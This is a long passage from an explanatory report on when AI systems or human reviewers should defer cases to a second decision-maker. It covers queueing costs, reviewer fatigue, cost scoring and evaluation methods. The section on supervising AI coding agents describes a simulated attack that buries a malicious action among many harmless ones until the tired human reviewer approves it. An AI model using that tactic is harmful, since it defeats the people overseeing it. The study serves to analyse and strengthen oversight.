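Reliance may also have changed during the trial. The increase in detection was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent among all of them, so it must have been well above 29 per cent among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more, although chance could also explain the difference. Researchers cannot observe such changes in a laboratory session of an hour or two.

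PRAIM's alerts come closest to measuring how much individual radiologists rely on the AI, because each radiologist had given her own assessment before the alert appeared. Once the follow-up is complete, the researchers will be able to count how often radiologists rejected a correct alert. However, no alert appeared when a radiologist found a mammogram suspicious and the AI had classified it as normal. She could see the normal tag before she started reading, so the researchers cannot tell from the data what she would have thought without it.

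*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers more directly. A radiologist made the final decision after a first reading by either an AI system or another radiologist. The set of mammograms contained far more cancers than normal.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Sensitivity, final decision | Specificity, first reading | Specificity, final decision |
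|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

When the AI read first, second readers removed more than a quarter of its false alarms but found few of the cancers it had missed. Adding a second reader raised sensitivity four times as much when a radiologist had read first. Second readers may have trusted the AI too much when it found nothing, or the cancers it missed may have been harder for people to see too. The difference may also be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the sensitivity of the AI alone spans about 15 percentage points.

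Organizations that use these systems could collect the missing evidence during normal work. The bank, for example, could hide the AI's recommendation on a small random sample of files until the loan officer had recorded her own decision, then compare those decisions with the ones she makes when she sees the recommendation first.

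## How queues and tired reviewers raise the cost of deferral

The deferral rule treats c, the cost of passing on one case, as fixed. But other files wait while the loan officer's colleague works on one, so a queue raises c. The colleague may also judge less accurately after fifty files, so fatigue raises q₂, the colleague's chance of error. Either effect means the officer should need a better reason to pass a file to the colleague on a busy day than on a quiet one.

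### A small queue

Suppose the colleague takes files from several officers and can decide 10 an hour on average. In the standard single-server model, files arrive at random, the time each one takes varies at random, and he handles them in order of arrival. If λ files arrive per hour and he can decide μ per hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. That is 30 minutes at 8 arrivals an hour and 60 minutes at 9, although he spends an average of six minutes working on each file in both cases. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit.

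Each extra file also delays other files. The colleague has λ/(μ − λ) files on average, which is 4 files when 8 arrive an hour and 9 files when 9 arrive. One more file adds μ/(μ − λ)² hours of total delay, the rate at which this average rises with λ. In the table, an error costs 100, the colleague's time on a file costs 10, and each hour an applicant waits costs 2.

| Files arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Total delay added by one more file | Cost of one more deferral |
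|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.4 hours | 10.8 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 15 |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 10 hours | 30 |

At 9 files an hour, the colleague has to lower the chance of error by 30 percentage points for a deferral to be worthwhile, compared with 10 if the bank ignores delay. An officer who thinks only of her own applicant counts just one of the ten hours of delay, so she thinks a reduction of 12 points is enough. These figures are long-run averages, and any particular morning may be much better or worse.

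Large platforms face the same problem. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) uses queueing theory to study Facebook's review system, which employs thousands of people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites company figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer a month.

Platforms typically send a post to a person when its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng point out that this rule overloads reviewers when many borderline posts arrive at once, and leaves unchecked some posts that reviewers had time for when few arrive. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected harm from relying on the AI's decision exceeds the estimated harm from delaying other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

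### A deferral cost that rises with the backlog

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for a language model that can pass questions to a pool of experts. Each question comes with the model's answer and a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or adds the question to a queue for the experts, who are assumed to be always right. It incurs a penalty for every wrong answer it accepts, for every deferral, and for every round that a question spends in the queue.

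The best policy defers a question when the expected cost of accepting the model's answer exceeds the *marginal cost of deferral*, which is the deferral fee plus the expected rise in all later costs from adding one more question to the queue. This is the deferral rule with q₂ = 0 and a c that depends on the backlog.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finish a question in 35 per cent of rounds. A system that ignored the queue would defer whenever the model had less than a 75 per cent chance of being right. For the last question of a run, the formulas give a threshold of 69 per cent if the queue is empty, 35 per cent if four questions are waiting and 9 per cent if seven are. Earlier in the run, the thresholds are the same or lower, because a deferral may also delay later questions.

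Saketos and colleagues also varied the experts' speed in a simulation with different costs. In that simulation, a system that did not account for the queue would always use a threshold of 87.5 per cent.

| Chance that the experts finish a question in a round | Average threshold for deferring | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 77% |
| 40% | 51% | 84% |
| 60% | 66% | 91% |
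| 80% | 76% | 96% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 99% |

When experts are slow, the policy keeps the queue short by accepting answers it would otherwise have sent to them. The average queue was below one question at every expert speed, so a manager who looked only at waiting times would not notice the loss of accuracy.

The system also has to estimate how reliable the model is at each confidence level, but it can check an answer only by deferring the question. If it used simple averages, a few lucky answers could lead it to accept every answer at that level, and it would then get no data to correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm therefore starts with a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy and defers more often until it has evidence.

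For the main tests, the researchers used three small Qwen language models' real answers to mathematical and medical questions, but simulated the queue and the experts. They measured how much more each algorithm cost than a policy that knew the model's accuracy from the start. In eight of nine tests, two algorithms that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times the excess cost of the best queue-aware version. In the ninth, the model was right 95 per cent of the time and there was little to defer.

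These ratios are so large partly because the queue-aware version had almost no excess cost. In one test on medical questions, a ratio of about 130 meant an excess cost of about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. With a weaker model, the excess cost was about 22 per hundred, which is a serious loss. When the experts could answer each question before the next one arrived, taking account of the queue made little or no difference.

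### A reviewer whose judgement gets worse

The experts in these models never tire, but real reviewers do seem to get worse over a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. The study compared times of day, so it does not show how much each extra case contributed. Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple images fell by more than 10 points from the first half of a session to the second. They selected these nine because of the decline, so the finding does not show how common it is.

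Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examines how such a decline would affect people who supervise AI coding agents, which run commands and edit files. A guard, an AI system with some fixed rules, gives each proposed action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. In Turan's model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. The reviewer's reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 per cent. If C is 25, the reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th request and a 20 per cent chance from the 65th onwards.

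Turan applied this model to 125 actions and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond these rates, more escalation makes the system less safe, because each new request pushes later ones further down the reviewer's list. Suppose the guard escalates one more action early in a day that will bring at least 65 requests. The reviewer is fresh and will catch any danger in it, but the reliability of review falls by 2 percentage points for each of 40 later requests, a total loss equal to 0.8 of a perfect review. The extra escalation therefore improves safety only if the action is more than 0.8 times as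 likely to be dangerous as those 40. About two-thirds of Turan's actions called for approval or blocking, so if the 40 are typical, the extra action must be at least 53 per cent likely to be dangerous.

Escalating more requests becomes harmful when the added requests are much safer than the ones they delay. Fatigue alone does not produce this turning point. If the guard's scores were meaningless, each extra request would be as likely to be dangerous as the others, and escalating more would on average still catch more dangerous requests, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of them.

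Turan measured the guard's scores on the 125 actions and compared them with labels that Turan alone had assigned. Three reviewers, all language models playing different characters, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky (a kappa of 0.52). The tired reviewer and the turning points in the table are simulated. Turan acknowledges assuming the shape of the decline rather than fitting it to data from people. A real reviewer would make some mistakes even when fresh, and might recover after a break.

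The same simulation suggests that an attacker could get a malicious action approved by burying it among many harmless ones and waiting for the reviewer to tire. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. With a guard that escalates 26 per cent, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. However, these results assume that the guard always escalates the malicious action, and a guard that escalates less is also more likely to let it run without review.

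Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). In their simulations, a person's accuracy first rises during a warm-up and then falls as deferred cases accumulate. A policy that tracked this workload was more accurate than earlier methods on four image datasets, whatever share of the cases went to the person. Mou and colleagues track whether the expert's recent decisions were right instead of assuming a particular curve, but a bank would usually learn this too late. Both groups tested their methods on simulated experts.

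### Dividing cases among several reviewers

An earlier approach sets a limit on each reviewer's workload and treats their accuracy as constant. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) take a batch of cases, such as a day's work, and estimate how likely each reviewer is to get each case right. A solver then assigns the cases to get the best expected result for the whole batch without putting any reviewer over the limit.

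Sending each case to the best available person can lead to fewer correct decisions overall. Suppose Anna and Ben can each take one more file. Anna has a 95 per cent chance of judging the first file correctly and a 90 per cent chance with the second. Ben's chances are 90 and 60 per cent. If Anna takes the first file because she is the better judge of it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. If they swap files, it is 1.8.

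Alves and colleagues tested the method on artificial bank-account applications that a model had flagged as possible fraud, with nine simulated analysts. They tried six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average, apparently compared with an earlier method that gives each case to the highest-scoring analyst who still has room. It beat the earlier method in five scenarios. In the sixth, the result was inconclusive, and the new method did no better than assigning cases at random.

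Errors cost 18 to 31 per cent less than with the classifier alone. But these figures leave out the cost of the analysts' time, and the test required the system to send them about nine-tenths of the alerts. In one scenario, about 90 reviews per hundred alerts saved the equivalent of 1.2 missed frauds, so reviewing would save money overall only if each review cost less than about 1.3 per cent of the cost of a missed fraud. The study provides evidence on how to divide a fixed amount of reviewing, but not on how much reviewing an organisation should buy.

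The method also ignores waiting within a batch. If each file has to go to a particular colleague, the colleagues can no longer share a queue. Suppose two colleagues can each decide 10 files an hour, and 16 files arrive each hour. In the standard queueing model, a file takes 17 minutes on average, including the wait and the decision, if they share a queue. If each has a separate queue receiving 8 files an hour, it takes 30 minutes, and better matching has to make up for the added delay.

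Alves and colleagues warn that the system may also send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate would look worse than everyone else's. They suggest assigning some cases at random so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

### A price per deferral or a fixed budget

A budget, or limit on the number of deferrals, implies a cost for each one. When the workload changes, a fixed cost per deferral lets the number of deferrals rise and fall with the number of difficult cases, whereas a fixed budget keeps that number the same and changes how much a case must gain from review to be deferred.

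Suppose the colleague can review 30 files a day. On Monday, 20 files would gain enough from his review to justify the basic cost of deferral, and on Tuesday 60 would. If the officers send him every file that meets this standard, he gets 20 files on Monday and two days' work on Tuesday. If they send him 30 files every day, they waste 10 reviews on Monday. The best simple rule is to send only files that meet the standard, up to a maximum of 30 a day, so that he gets 20 files on Monday and the 30 that would gain most from his review on Tuesday.

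A price on each deferral is enough when the organisation can buy more reviewing at a known rate, for example from an outside firm that charges per file and answers quickly. It also works when the reviewer has spare time and other useful work, because the price can reflect the value of that work. A budget suits a fixed staff, especially if nobody knows how quickly their judgement worsens as their workload grows. Alves and colleagues object to a constant price because analysts have days off and different shifts, which a price chosen in advance cannot account for.

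The budget has to cover a short enough period, because a limit of 600 files a month would still allow 200 in one day. Even with a daily limit, the officers see files one at a time and may use up all 30 places before noon. A referral penalty that rises with the backlog avoids this by making referrals harder to justify as the queue grows. Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods during training. They set a budget, and their algorithm raises the penalty for deferring while the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it while the policy stays below.

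Any budget also needs a rule for the cases that exceed it. When the queue in Saketos and colleagues' model is full, the system accepts the language model's answer. That may be tolerable for a routine question, but not when a coding agent is about to delete a company's files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. It also recommends planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers still catch them.

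*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests dividing long or high-stakes oversight into shifts so that people can rest. Turan's formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the guard escalated all 125 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, a single reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 52 per cent of the dangerous actions. Two such reviewers splitting the requests equally would miss about 23 per cent.

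## How to score errors and excessive deferral together

To compare arrangements, an organisation needs a score that counts errors and deferrals in the same unit. Ranking arrangements by final accuracy alone rewards sending the most cases to a good second decision-maker, while ranking them by deferral rate alone rewards sending none.

### Total cost

The simplest such score is

total cost = misses × price of a miss + false alarms × price of a false alarm + deferrals × deferral cost.

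At the bank, a miss is lending to someone who fails to repay, and a false alarm is rejecting someone who would have repaid. Both counts cover final decisions, whether the AI or a reviewer made them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses this score and gives a reviewer's mistake the same weight as the AI's.

In the invented month at the bank, the officer made 17 errors on the files she kept, and her colleague made 6 on the 30 she deferred. At 400 euros an error and 50 a deferral, the month cost 10,700 euros. If she had decided every file herself, she would have made 29 errors, costing 11,600 euros. A manager who counted only the officer's errors would see a drop from 29 to 17, however many her colleague made.

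Suppose the bank tries three arrangements on 1,000 files each. An error costs 1, and the last four columns give the total cost at different deferral costs.

| Arrangement | Errors | Deferrals | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 | **120** |
| Free deferral | 70 | 300 | **85** | 100 | 130 | 190 |
| Flag-restricted deferral | 85 | 100 | 90 | **95** | **105** | 125 |

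Free deferral avoids 15 more errors than flag-restricted deferral but needs 200 more deferrals, so it scores best only if each deferral counts as less than 15/200, or 0.075, of an error. Flag-restricted deferral avoids 35 more errors than no deferral and needs 100 deferrals, so it scores best if each deferral counts as between 0.075 and 0.35 of an error. Above 0.35, the officer should decide every file herself.

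A manager who compared free deferral only with no deferral would be misled. Free deferral avoids 50 errors with 300 deferrals, so it beats no deferral up to a cost of about 0.167 per deferral. But at costs between 0.075 and 0.167, the bank would do better with the flag than with free deferral.

The answer also depends on which errors each arrangement avoids. Suppose a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, and the errors divide as follows:

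| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Cost of errors, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 60 | 60 | 360 |
| Free deferral | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| Flag-restricted deferral | 40 | 45 | 245 |

Free deferral now has the lowest total cost until a deferral costs 0.475 times as much as a false alarm, because the flag blocks many of the referrals that would have prevented a miss. Flag-restricted deferral has the lowest total cost between 0.475 and 1.15. If the bank priced every error as a false alarm, it would switch to flag-restricted deferral at 0.075, which is far too low.

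*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the same kind of break-even price for another system, an AI that defers whenever conformal prediction leaves no possible answer or more than one.

### What the confirmation tree is worth

The same calculation applies to the hybrid confirmation tree, which calls a second person when the first disagrees with the AI. In the worked example with independent errors, the tree was 7.24 percentage points more accurate than a person who saw the AI's advice, and it needed 38 extra reviews per hundred cases. It is therefore worth using in place of advice if a review is weighted at less than 0.19 of an error (7.24/38). With the shared errors considered earlier, the tree gains 5.2 points with 30 extra reviews, and the limit falls to 0.17.

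The limit is much lower if the alternative is to use the AI's answer without human review. The tree then gains only 2.6 points and needs 138 human judgements per hundred cases, so it scores better only if each judgement counts as less than about 0.02 of an error.

These limits weight all errors equally, but the tree lets through more of the AI's mistakes than the advised person does. Per hundred cases, the tree makes 8.64 fewer errors when the AI is right and 1.4 more when the AI is wrong. If letting an AI mistake through is more than about six times as harmful as overriding a correct answer, the tree is worse than advice even without counting the extra reviews.

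### Three penalties for excessive deferral

A bank may also want to use a penalty to influence how often its officers defer. It could charge a fee for every deferral, only for deferrals above a quota, or only for those that proved unnecessary. Suppose an error costs 100, a deferral costs the bank 10, and the colleague errs on 8 per cent of files. Suppose also that the officer bears the cost of every final error, including her colleague's, and knows her own chance of error. By the deferral rule, she should defer when that chance exceeds 18 per cent.

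| Penalty | She defers when her chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 for every deferral | 18% |
| 10 for each deferral above a quota | 8% if she has free places to spare, otherwise 18% |
| 10 for each deferral that corrected no error | 16.5% |
| 40 for each deferral that corrected no error | 35% |

The fee for every deferral leads to the right choices because she pays what the bank pays.

A quota works in a busy month but leads her to over-delegate in a quiet one. Suppose the quota is 30 and only 12 files are worth passing on. If she fills the other 18 places with files on which she has a 12 per cent chance of error, each deferral saves 4 in expected errors but costs 10, so the bank loses 108 in total. This objection does not apply if the colleague is salaried and would otherwise be idle, because the extra deferrals then cost the bank almost nothing.

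Like the daily budget considered earlier, a deferral quota has to be a maximum, not a target. Yu and colleagues prove that raising the maximum never increases the expected cost if the system defers the cases with the largest expected saving, though each additional deferral saves less than the one before.

A quota also doesn't determine which cases should fill it. Under the deferral rule, the answers most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth reviewing, and *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same point.

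Charging only for deferrals that proved unnecessary, which sounds fairest, would still penalise most sensible deferrals, because they correct no error. A fee of 10 is slightly too low because the officer doesn't pay it when her colleague corrects a mistake. A fee of about 12 would restore the right threshold. But a bank that wants to discourage unnecessary deferrals may set the fee much higher. At 40, the officer would keep files on which she has a 30 per cent chance of error, and the bank would lose an expected 12 on each.

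This penalty is also the easiest to evade. To find out whether a deferral changed anything, the bank has to compare the final decision with the officer's provisional one. She can avoid the penalty by recording an answer she believes is wrong, so that her colleague appears to correct her. If the bank waits for the true outcome instead, it may be years before it can apply the penalty.

Reviewers' behaviour can change sharply near the break-even point. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check another AI's drafts after telling it the error rate and how many minutes checking would take and errors would waste. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near the point where both would take the same expected time. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a full check would take 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30 minutes to errors.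 The model checked every line in 54 per cent of those reviews. People may respond more gradually, but a slightly wrong fee could matter a lot if many of an officer's files are close to the threshold.

The fee for every deferral is the best choice for comparing arrangements. The share of deferrals that changed nothing is still useful as a diagnostic. If an officer's colleague almost never changes her provisional decision on a certain type of file, she can probably stop sending that type.

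### Over-reliance when some cases move to a second person

An option to defer also makes the usual measure of over-reliance ambiguous. Suppose the AI gives 100 wrong outputs and they end up as follows:

| What happens to the wrong output | Number |
|---|---|
| First overseer accepts it | 20 |
| First overseer rejects it | 40 |
| First overseer defers, second decision-maker accepts it | 15 |
| First overseer defers, second decision-maker rejects it | 25 |

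The first overseer accepted 20 of the 60 wrong outputs she kept, or 33 per cent. Dividing her 20 by all 100 wrong outputs gives 20 per cent, but this counts every deferral as a success. The second decision-maker accepted 15 more, which brings the final figure to 35 per cent. This is the right figure for judging the whole arrangement because it counts every wrong output that took effect.

Whether the option to defer helped depends on what the first overseer would have done with the 40 outputs she passed on, and none of these figures shows that. If she would have accepted 22 of them, deferral reduced over-reliance from 42 to 35 per cent. If she was already suspicious of them and would have accepted only 8, deferral raised it from 28 to 35 per cent. Her score on the outputs she kept is 33 per cent in both cases.

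That score can also change even if she treats the files she keeps as before. If she starts passing on wrong outputs that she would have rejected, she will accept a larger share of the wrong outputs she keeps, so her over-reliance will appear to rise.

An evaluation should therefore report all four counts for the AI's wrong outputs and the equivalent four for its correct outputs, where a rejection by either person is under-reliance. Asking the first overseer for a provisional decision on each case she defers would supply the missing comparison, as long as she has no reason to misreport it.

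### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Yu and colleagues applied the total-cost score to a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm salmon. For each day, a policy either uses the model's answer or requests an expert review. In the main scenario, a missed warm day adds 100 to the total, a false alarm adds 3 and a review adds 1. Yu and colleagues chose these values for illustration. The model alone was right on 92.7 per cent of the 1,208 test days.

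With a perfect reviewer, the results were:

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, warning when a warm day is more likely than not | 0% | about 2.62 |
| Model alone, with its cut-off adjusted to the error costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule, based on the model's confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| A separately trained estimate of the model's error risk | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| An earlier hand-made rule | 74.8% | 1.244 |

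In the paper, the hand-made rule sent 93.2 per cent of the model's errors to the reviewer, more than any other policy, but it cost twice as much as a model with an adjusted cut-off and no reviewer. A score that counted only the errors a policy catches would have ranked this rule first.

Yu and colleagues then varied the cost of a miss from 1 to 500, and the share of days that the trained policy sent for review rose from 1.7 to 44 per cent. When a miss cost 5, the policy cost 0.275 per day, against 0.268 for the model alone, so the reviews cost slightly more than they saved. Over the whole test period, that difference equals the cost of only about eight reviews and could be due to chance. When a miss cost 10, the policy's total cost was 19.2 per cent lower than that of the model alone, and when a miss cost 100, it was 78.4 per cent lower.

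That last figure overstates the benefit of review because the comparison is with a model that warns only when a warm day is more likely than not, which is a poor cut-off when a miss counts 33 times as much as a false alarm. Against the model with an adjusted cut-off, the trained policy saved only about 5 per cent, while Chow's rule saved 30 per cent.

The reviewer in these comparisons never errs. Yu and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time, but left the policy's assumption of a perfect reviewer unchanged. Final accuracy fell to 91.3 per cent, below the 92.7 per cent of the model alone. The model was right on about 93 per cent of the days that the policy sent for review, so a 90 per cent reviewer added errors. The model's accuracy on those days was high because the heavy penalty for a miss led the policy to send many days that the model had classified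 as safe, probably correctly.

The trained policy's total cost was 0.567 per day with a perfect reviewer and 1.994 with one who was right 70 per cent of the time. Because the simulated mistakes were random, the expected cost rises linearly with the reviewer's error rate and would be about 1.04 for a reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time. With that reviewer, the system is less accurate than the unadjusted model but has a much lower cost, apparently because the reviews still prevent many high-cost misses. The adjusted model's cost is lower still.

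The accuracy a reviewer needs therefore depends heavily on the score and the alternative:

| Comparison | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy, against the unadjusted model | 93% |
| Total cost, against the unadjusted model | 57% |
| Total cost, against the model with an adjusted cut-off | 99.4% |

The last two figures follow from the same proportional rise in cost. A policy that accounts for the reviewer's mistakes does somewhat better. With a reviewer who was right 70 per cent of the time, it sent 36.8 per cent of days to the reviewer instead of 44 and reduced the cost from 1.994 to 1.563, still far above the adjusted model's cost.

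Assuming a perfect reviewer can also make excessive deferral look sensible. Yu and colleagues moved the system to ten other river stations, where a safeguard against unfamiliar data sent all days for review. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. Real reviewers might also do worse than the simulated ones on the hardest days, because the simulation made mistakes equally likely on every day.

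### Finding out what deferral changed

A total-cost score can show which arrangement had the lower total cost, but a bank also needs to know how much of the difference came from deferral. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) analyses an AI system's deferral to a person as if it were a medical treatment. The effect on a deferred case is the difference between the result with the human's answer and the result the AI's answer would have given. An evaluator can calculate this effect directly if the AI's answers to the deferred cases are on record.

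The average effect on deferred cases is larger than the gain for the whole system, because

gain in final accuracy = deferral rate × average effect on deferred cases.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven methods of deferral on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. For the most accurate method on each real dataset, the results included:

| Task | Share deferred | Gain on deferred cases | Approximate gain across all cases |
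|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 10% | 29.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Classifying everyday images | 10% | 26.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Reading chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Classifying galaxies | 10% | 9.6 points, not significant | 1.0 point |

The gain on deferred cases is the figure to compare with the cost of a deferral. At the bank's threshold of 12.5 points, the first three would be worthwhile and the fourth would not. Someone who saw only the 3-point gain across all the hate-speech cases could easily dismiss a very productive set of deferrals.

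An average can also hide differences between groups. On the X-rays, deferral improved accuracy significantly for male patients, by up to 26.2 points, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. The result is worth investigating, but a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other do not prove that the effects differ.

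Sometimes nobody knows what the AI would have answered on the deferred cases. If the system defers every case above a certain score, an evaluator can still compare accuracy just above and just below that cut-off. Cases on either side should be nearly alike, so a jump in accuracy at the cut-off measures the effect of deferring the borderline cases. This method, called regression discontinuity, is valid only if nothing else affecting accuracy changes abruptly at the same point. It also needs many cases close to the cut-off, and most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on real data were not statistically significant.

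The effect at the cut-off shows whether to defer slightly more or slightly less. Palomba and colleagues point out that this effect should be close to zero at the cut-off that makes the system most accurate. If deferrals cost money, the best cut-off is where the effect equals c/L. In the example of 1,000 files, free deferral raises accuracy on deferred files by an average of 16.7 points, but its 200 additional deferrals avoid only 7.5 errors per hundred. At a deferral cost of 0.10, the average gain looks high enough, even though the bank should defer less.

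These methods are harder to apply when the first overseer is a person. The loan officer has no numerical cut-off, and the bank may have no record of her provisional decisions. The bank could instead return a small random sample of her referrals to her for a decision, and compare her error rate on those with her colleague's on the rest. If only flagged files can go to her colleague, the bank could also compare files just above and just below the flag's cut-off, which would measure the effect of allowing her to defer.

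All these comparisons assume that deferring one case has no effect on the others. That assumption fails if deferrals create a long queue, tire the colleague who handles them, or lead an officer to read less carefully because help is available. To include such effects, the bank would have to randomly assign whole teams or weeks to different arrangements and compare their total costs.

### How much review a target requires

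Some organisations must meet a minimum standard and want to know how much human review that will take. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence.

The researchers used half the cases to look for the confidence cut-off that would send the fewest cases to a human while keeping at least 81 per cent of final answers correct. They then tested that cut-off on the other half against a target of 76 per cent. A system qualified only if the lower limit of a 95 per cent confidence bound reached the target. No clinician reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of them right, and calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy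 at which each system would still qualify.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a human | Final accuracy | Lower limit | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | *does not qualify* |

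Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its estimated accuracy was above the target, but the evidence was too weak for it to qualify.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both ended well above the 76 per cent accuracy target, so the review percentages are higher than the minimum needed to reach it. Part of the excess comes from the safety margin, and part from systems that state only a few levels of confidence and so allow only a few cut-offs. Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, sent 61.9 per cent of cases to a human while MiniMax M3 sent 33.9 per cent, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen had the better confidence signal. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

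The assumption about reviewers' accuracy matters even more. No arrangement could exceed 90 per cent accuracy in this test, however good the AI. Of the 15 systems that qualified, only 12 would still qualify if reviewers were right 80 per cent of the time, and only 5 if they were right 75 per cent of the time. One of the 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro, qualified only by sending every case to a human. Flagged cases tend to be hard for people too, so an organisation should measure its reviewers' accuracy on those cases before relying on such a result.

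A target is useful when a contract or regulator sets one, but it doesn't show whether meeting it is worth the money. If each system was as accurate without review on the second half of the cases as on the first, review avoided about 44 errors per hundred cases sent for Sonnet 5 and about 26 for GPT-5.4. If reviewing a case costs 30% as much as an error, review would save money with Sonnet 5 but not with GPT-5.4, although both meet the target.

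An organisation can also plot the best result it could get for every possible amount of review. Muric and Minton did this for a record-matching system. Its F1 score was above 0.985 with less than 3 per cent of pairs reviewed and close to 0.99 with less than 5 per cent, so extra review soon brought little benefit. But they had no correct answers to check against, so the curve depends on their assumptions that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes.

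### Who should set the prices

The people whose work is scored should not be the only ones who set the penalties for errors and deferrals. The loan officer would benefit from a low penalty for deferral, because it makes blame easier to pass on, while her colleague would benefit from a high one, because he would receive fewer cases. A company selling the AI system would benefit from penalties that make its product score well.

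Even the bank's management sees only part of the harm, because the bank pays for bad loans and the colleague's time, while a wrongly rejected applicant bears much of the harm from that error and every applicant bears the delay. The bank should therefore consult people who can speak for applicants. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) says that organisations must estimate the cost of errors, the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate, or set them through a documented policy process. It would be sensible to do this before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose values that make their preferred arrangement score best.

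An organisation that doesn't state how it weighs one kind of error against another still weighs them implicitly. In *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a synthetic dataset for testing how to assign fraud alerts, the goal is to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly refusing no more than 5 per cent of honest applicants. Suppose that raising this limit to 6 per cent would mean refusing 99 more honest applicants and catching 3 more frauds. A bank that keeps the limit at 5 per cent is then acting as if one missed fraud is less serious than 33 wrongful refusals, and stating that ratio would let others object to it.

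The deferral cost is harder to set because it rises as the queue gets longer, an effect that *Queue & AI* (2026) also includes. A value estimated in a quiet month would be too low in a busy one.

An evaluation should report the numbers of misses, false alarms and deferrals, and then the total cost under a range of assumed costs for each. Readers who disagree with the assumed costs can substitute their own. Chatrath and colleagues keep their measurements separate from assumptions about costs and reviewers for the same purpose. A range may also show that a disagreement about costs doesn't change which policy to choose. In the example of 1,000 files, flag-restricted deferral is the right choice whether a deferral costs 0.10 or 0.30 of an error.

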